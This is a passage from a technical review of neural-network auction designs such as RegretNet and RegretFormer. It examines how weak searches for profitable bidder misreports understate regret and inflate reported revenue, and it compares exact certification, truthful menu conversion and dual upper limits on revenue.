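Item-wise Myerson and the VCG mechanism provably have zero regret, so researchers can calculate their revenue assuming everyone bids truthfully. For RegretNet and similar networks, researchers justify the same assumption by reporting a small regret. The networks' reported revenue can mislead for two reasons. The search for profitable lies may miss the most profitable ones, in which case the true regret is higher than reported. And even if the true regret is small, the revenue may be well above what any truthful auction can earn.

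### How hard to search for lies

Regret measured by searching for profitable lies is only a lower bound on the true regret, because the search may miss a more profitable lie than the best one it finds.

*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared the searches for profitable lies used in four papers. One of the networks in those papers, ALGnet, trains a second network to propose lies (Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg, 2020, *Auction Learning as a Two-Player Game*). Another, CITransNet, takes descriptions of the bidders and items as input along with the bids.

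| Network | Starting points | Steps from each | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.1 |
| ALGnet | 300 | 300 | 0.001 |
| RegretFormer | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| CITransNet | 100 | 200 | 0.001 |

They then applied the first three searches to each other's networks, for three bidders and ten items with uniform values. The table shows the average regret each search found.

| Network | RegretNet's search | ALGnet's search | RegretFormer's search |
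|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.0016 | 0.0004 | 0.0016 |
| ALGnet | 0.0048 | 0.0016 | 0.0039 |
| RegretFormer | 0.0106 | 0.1440 | 0.0052 |

RegretFormer's measured regret is 28 times as high under ALGnet's search settings as under its own. ALGnet's search takes much smaller steps, which helped it find more regret in RegretFormer, but it found less regret than the other searches did in the other two networks. No single search is best for every network, so the highest figure in each row is the best estimate of that network's regret.

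Running the search for more steps also raises the measured regret. For ALGnet's own auction, going from 100 to 2,000 steps increased it 33-fold, from 0.00014 to 0.0047. ALGnet's designers used 300 steps, which found only a third as much regret as 2,000 steps did. With five bidders and ten items, the most thorough search took 217 hours and found a regret of 0.0052, while a three-hour search found 0.00015.

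### Searching one item at a time

If a bidder can bid 1,000 different amounts on each of ten items, he has 10³⁰ possible reports, far too many to check. You et al. therefore start with lies about one item at a time, keeping the other nine bids truthful, which leaves 10,000 reports to check for each bidder and each set of values.

Regret is the most a bidder can gain by lying, so the gain from the best lie about a single item is a lower limit on it. For ALGnet with three bidders and ten items, this limit was 0.0022, higher than the 0.0016 the original search found. The original search had therefore missed profitable lies that changed the bid on only one item.

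A bidder may gain more by lying about several items at once than about one. The method therefore starts an ordinary search from the single-item lies and from a report that combines the best lie for each item. For RegretFormer, You and colleagues also started from 240 random points. In auctions small enough to check every combination of bids on a fine grid, the method found almost exactly the same regret as the grid check. For five bidders and ten items, it matched the result of the 217-hour search in 1.2 hours.

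| Network | Bidders and items | Reported revenue | Regret, original search | Regret, new search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 2 and 2 | 0.878 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| RegretFormer | 2 and 2 | 0.902 | 0.0006 | 0.0217 |
| RegretFormer | 2 and 5 | 2.46 | 0.0015 | 0.0426 |
| RegretNet | 3 and 10 | 5.54 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| ALGnet | 3 and 10 | 5.55 | 0.0016 | 0.0047 |
| RegretFormer | 3 and 10 | 6.18 | 0.0052 | 0.3658 |
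| RegretNet | 5 and 10 | 6.76 | 0.0047 | 0.0053 |

RegretNet's original figures hold up well, but RegretFormer's do not. With three bidders and ten items, RegretFormer's true regret is at least 71 times the reported one. The items are worth at most 7.50 to the bidders on average, and the revenue is 6.18 when they bid truthfully, so they keep at most 1.32 in total, or 0.44 each. A bidder who could add 0.366 to that by lying has no good reason to be honest, so the revenue of 6.18 is a poor guide to what a seller would earn.

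### Finding the best lie exactly

Curry, Goldstein and colleagues had already shown in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020) how to calculate regret exactly for a given set of values. They rebuilt RegretNet from piecewise linear functions, so that an integer program, a standard kind of optimization problem, could represent the network exactly. A solver can then find a bidder's most profitable lie and prove that no other lie is more profitable.

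The ordinary search found only about 60% to 80% of the true average regret. In auctions of two items to two bidders, the networks earned between 0.874 and 0.882, and each bidder's true regret averaged between 0.011 and 0.017. In a few cases, a bidder could gain about 0.1 by misreporting.

With two bidders and two items, the solver took 2 to 17 seconds for each bidder and set of values. With a third item, it took almost three minutes. Curry and colleagues did not try ten items. Their proof covers only the sets of values they checked, so the average regret over all possible values remains an estimate.

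### Why a small regret can hide a larger error

Regret measures what a bidder gains by lying, but the seller may lose much more when he does. Suppose a buyer values an item at 0.5. He can have a 50% chance of it for 0.200, which gains him 0.050, or a 60% chance for 0.251, which gains him 0.049. If the auction gives him the second option when he bids truthfully, his regret is 0.001. But if he lies to get the first, the seller loses 0.051. The buyer gains less than the seller loses because he also gives up a 10% chance of the item, which is worth 0.050 to him.

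A seller can combine many small overcharges of this kind to earn more than the optimum on paper. With one item and one buyer whose value is uniform between 0 and 1, no truthful mechanism earns more than 0.25. Suppose the seller divides the item into ten tickets, each giving a 10% chance of winning it:

- The first ticket costs 0.0445 and goes to every buyer who reports a value of at least 0.445.
- The second costs 0.0465 and goes to everyone who reports at least 0.455.
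- Each further ticket costs 0.001 more than the last and requires a report 0.01 higher.

A buyer with value 0.455 has to take the second ticket, which is worth 0.0455 to him and costs 0.0465. Only 9% of buyers get a ticket that costs more than it is worth to them, and they lose at most 0.001 on it. The average regret is 0.000045, and no truthful buyer would do better by staying away. If everyone is truthful, revenue is 0.2536, which is 1.4% above the maximum. But if buyers report whatever suits them best, they avoid the overpriced tickets and revenue falls to 0.2491, a drop of about a hundred times the average regret.

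Trained networks show the same effect. The next table covers one buyer and two items with uniform values, where the maximum revenue is 0.549.

| Network and source | Average regret | Reported revenue | Above the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet, Rahme and colleagues | 0.0001 | 0.552 | 0.5% |
| RegretNet, You and colleagues | 0.0002 | 0.553 | 0.7% |
| ALGnet, Rahme and colleagues | 0.0006 | 0.555 | 1.1% |
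| RegretNet, Stein and colleagues | 0.0011 | 0.572 | 4.2% |
| RegretNet with other training settings, Rahme and colleagues | 0.0012 | 0.573 | 4.3% |
| RegretFormer, You and colleagues | 0.0017 | 0.575 | 4.7% |
| Rebuilt RegretNet, Curry and colleagues | 0.0190 | 0.593 | 8.0% |

The first three differences could be due to chance, because an average over 10,000 simulated sales has a standard error of about 0.004 here. The others are too large to be due to chance. When regret is about 0.001, a network's reported revenue can be too high by more than 0.02.

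Two of the later auctions had a regret only slightly above 0.001, but their reported revenue exceeded the maximum by over 4%. This weakens the argument by Dütting and colleagues that a regret below 0.001 was unlikely to explain RegretNet's gains over older methods.

Researchers can also raise reported revenue by letting training tolerate more regret. Rahme and colleagues trained RegretNet for three bidders and ten items with three schedules for penalizing regret. The revenues were 4.83, 5.53 and 5.88, with regrets of 0.0007, 0.0017 and 0.0047 respectively. Selling each item separately with Myerson's auction earns 5.31, so the choice of schedule determined whether RegretNet appeared to beat it.

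### Turning an almost truthful auction into a truthful one

With a single buyer, the seller can remove the regret completely and limit the revenue she loses by doing so. Rahme and colleagues credit this result to Noam Nisan.

The seller lists every outcome the network can produce, with its price, as a menu. She then discounts every price by the same percentage δ and lets the buyer choose. This takes more money off the expensive entries, so it discourages the buyer from switching to a much cheaper one.

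Suppose the network would have given a buyer an entry at price s, and his regret was r. At the original prices, no other entry was more than r better for him. If he now prefers an entry with the original price s′, the discount must have favoured that entry by at least −r, so δs′ − δs ≥ −r, or

s′ ≥ s − r/δ.

If the network's revenue is P and its average regret is R, the new menu therefore earns at least (1 − δ)(P − R/δ). This is largest when δ = √(R/P), where it equals

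(√P − √R)².

The seller loses at most about 2√(PR). This bound is proportional to the square root of the regret, which is much larger than the regret itself when the regret is small. For RegretNet's auction with two items, P = 0.553 and R = 0.00023, so the guaranteed revenue is 0.531. A single price for the bundle earns 0.544, so the guarantee does not show that the network earns more than that simple auction.

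A seller with one buyer can offer the network's outcomes as a menu, with or without a discount, and calculate the menu's revenue when the buyer makes the choice, so she doesn't have to rely on the guarantee.

With several bidders, the conversion can fail because a discount may lead two bidders to switch to the same item. Researchers have proved a similar result for BIC auctions, but Rahme and colleagues call the question for DSIC auctions a major open problem.

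They still propose √P − √R as a score for comparing auctions with several bidders, where R is the total regret of all bidders. By this score, revenue of 1.00 with a regret of 0.01 is better than revenue of 1.01 with a regret of 0.02. The next table shows the square of this score, which is comparable with revenue, using the regrets from You and colleagues' search.

| Network | Bidders and items | Reported revenue | Total regret | Squared score | Better classic auction |
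|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 1 and 2 | 0.553 | 0.0002 | 0.531 | 0.544 |
| RegretNet | 2 and 2 | 0.878 | 0.0005 | 0.836 | 0.839 |
| RegretNet | 3 and 10 | 5.54 | 0.005 | 5.22 | 5.31 |
| RegretFormer | 3 and 10 | 6.18 | 1.10 | 2.07 | 5.31 |
| RegretNet | 5 and 10 | 6.76 | 0.026 | 5.94 | 6.72 |

Only the first row gives a proven guarantee. In every row, the score is below the revenue of the better classic auction, so regret this large could in principle explain the network's whole advantage. It probably doesn't explain all of it in the second row, because GemNet, which is exactly truthful, earns about as much there.

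### An upper limit on truthful revenue

Another way to check a network's reported revenue, without measuring regret, is to compare it with an upper limit on what any DSIC auction can earn. If the reported figure exceeds that limit, it must be too high. Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026) calculate such limits in *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*, using the flow method described earlier, in which weighted misreports give each bidder a virtual value for each item.

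The method first rounds every value up to one of a fixed number of levels. For DSIC auctions, each bidder needs a separate flow for every combination of the other bids. These are too many to store, so a neural network takes the other bids as input and outputs how each of the bidder's types divides the flow that reaches it. Some goes to other types, and at least a small share always drains away. Solving a set of linear equations then gives the exact amounts.

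The flow is valid whatever shares the network chooses, so it gives a correct upper limit on revenue for the rounded values, though bad training makes that limit less useful. With RegretNet, by contrast, a weak search makes the auction look better than it is.

An upper limit on revenue for rounded values may not hold for the original ones, because with several items, higher values can lower the maximum revenue. For uniform values, Jiang and colleagues solve this by copying the flow used for the rounded values to the original ones. Suppose there are 50 levels, so 0.513 rounds up to 0.52. The type at 0.513 then receives flow only from types that also lie 0.007 below their levels. These types are spaced the same way as the levels, so the virtual value at 0.513 is exactly 0.007 lower than at 0.52. Averaging over all the original values gives a valid limit that is lower than the one for rounded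 values.

With two bidders and two items, the limit on revenue falls from 1.186 with two levels per value to 0.944 with ten and 0.892 with fifty. An exact linear program became too large at twelve levels. Jiang and colleagues also tested the method on problems with known solutions. It reproduced the optimum in Yao's cases with two possible values. For one buyer and two uniform items, it gave 0.558 with 50 levels and 0.552 with 200, while the true maximum is 0.549.

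The next table compares this limit with what the auctions earn. Figures in brackets are measured regrets.

| Two items, uniform values | Two bidders | Three bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Item-wise Myerson | 0.833 | 1.063 |
| Bundled Myerson | 0.839 | 1.016 |
| GemNet | 0.876 | 1.079 |
| Upper limit for DSIC auctions | 0.892 | 1.120 |
| RegretNet, Jiang and colleagues | 0.908 (0.001) | 1.111 (0.002) |
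| RegretNet, Stein and colleagues | 0.882 (0.0008) | 1.128 (0.0028) |

With two bidders, no DSIC auction can earn 0.908, so this figure is at least 1.8% too high. GemNet earns at least 98% of the optimum. It may be closer to the optimum than that, because the upper limit on revenue with 50 levels was 1.6% too high in the solved case with one buyer. If the error is similar here, the optimum is about 0.878. The limit also rules out the figure of 0.898 in the text of the GemNet paper and supports the 0.878 in its table.

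With three bidders, RegretNet's reported revenue of 1.111 is below the limit of 1.120, so Jiang and colleagues have not shown that it is too high. It could still exceed the optimum, which may lie anywhere between 1.079 and 1.120. Stein and colleagues' average of 1.128 over ten training runs is slightly above the limit, but the difference is so small that sampling error could explain part of it.

The limits also imply that item-wise Myerson earns at least 93% of the optimum with two bidders and 95% with three, so no DSIC auction could add more than about 7% and 5%, respectively.

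### Where the 0.908 comes from

Jiang et al. conclude that RegretNet overstates revenue, but their figure of 0.908 is higher than other results for the same network and sale. Dütting et al. originally reported 0.878. You et al. also got 0.878, and their stronger search did not raise the regret of 0.0003. Ten training runs by Stein et al. averaged 0.882. All of these are below the limit.

The 0.908 may come from RegretFormer, since the same figure appears in the GemNet paper in a column that covers both networks. In You and colleagues' tests, RegretFormer earned 0.902 with a reported regret of 0.0006, but the stronger search found a regret of 0.0217. If the 0.908 auction is similar, its true regret is far above the reported 0.001. The figure may also come from a RegretNet trained with a weaker search or a milder penalty for regret, since Rahme and colleagues found that the penalty schedule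 changes revenue by much more than 3%.

So the limit shows that one auction's reported revenue is too high, not that every RegretNet's is. But a network's reported revenue can be too high without exceeding the limit. For two bidders and two items, the reported revenue of Curry and colleagues' networks was at most 0.882, although their true regret was above 0.01.

### Looking inside a trained auction

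Researchers can also examine how a network arrives at its decisions, as Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) did with CITransNet in *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*. At an intermediate stage, CITransNet represents each bidder-item pair with 64 numbers. Kong and colleagues trained a second network to rewrite these numbers as a combination of at most 32 features from a list of 512, hoping that individual features would have clear meanings.

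They then asked whether any features match Myerson's auction for one item and two bidders with uniform values. That auction has three possible outcomes: no sale, a win for the first bidder or a win for the second. One feature tends to be low when Myerson's auction would not sell. If we pick one no-sale case and one sale case at random, the feature is lower in the no-sale case 96.4% of the time. Two other features, one for each bidder, identify the cases in which that bidder should win, with scores of 91.3% and 92.8% on the same measure.

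These matches are less impressive than they look. For uniform values, Myerson's auction sells exactly when at least one bidder bids at least half of his highest possible value. The larger of the two bids, each divided by that bidder's highest possible value, would therefore identify the no-sale cases perfectly. Any network that has learned to sell at roughly the right times must contain a similar quantity.

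Changing a feature is a better test of whether the network uses it. When Kong and colleagues removed the no-sale feature, the network's average error relative to Myerson's auction rose by 0.0020 for allocations and 0.0005 for payments. Doubling the feature reduced these errors by 0.0014 and 0.0003. The changes are in the expected direction, but they are so small that the network must rely mostly on other features.

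For five items, Kong et al. found 165 features that, when strengthened, steadily changed an outcome such as revenue. Strengthening 26 of these significantly increased regret, and strengthening 17 reduced it. This could help designers find the source of a bidder's incentive to lie. However, the study measures regret with 60 starting points and 200 steps of size 0.001. You et al. had tested CITransNet's own search, which used the same number and size of steps but 100 starting points. For three bidders and ten items, CITransNet's search found a regret of 0.0002, while the search by You et al. found 0.0048.

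### What a comparison should report

"Regret below 0.001" is too imprecise to support a claimed revenue gain of a few percent. A paper should give the actual figure, say whether it is per bidder or a total, and report how many starting points and steps the search used and how large the steps were. It should also show that a longer search finds little more regret. The check of one item at a time is quick to add, as it took You and colleagues about half an hour for five bidders and ten items.

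Average regret can be low even when a few bidders could gain a lot by misreporting their values, so the largest regret found matters too. In Curry and colleagues' auctions, it was several times the average. Bidders are likely to discover these opportunities if a seller runs the same auction repeatedly.

Small revenue gains are also hard to judge without knowing how much results vary between training runs. With five bidders and ten items, ALGnet's revenue averaged 6.781 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.050. Item-wise Myerson earns 6.716, so ALGnet's gain of 0.065 is only slightly larger than the standard deviation, even before accounting for regret.

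Where possible, researchers should replace an approximately truthful auction with an exactly truthful one before they compare revenue. This is easy with one buyer, because the network's outcomes already form a menu. With several bidders and a few items, they can compare the network with GemNet and with an upper limit on revenue, but Jiang and colleagues have calculated such limits for continuous values only for two items. For three bidders and ten items, a simple limit is the items' total value of 7.50. RegretFormer's reported revenue of 6.18 is well below that, so only the stronger search for lies revealed a problem.
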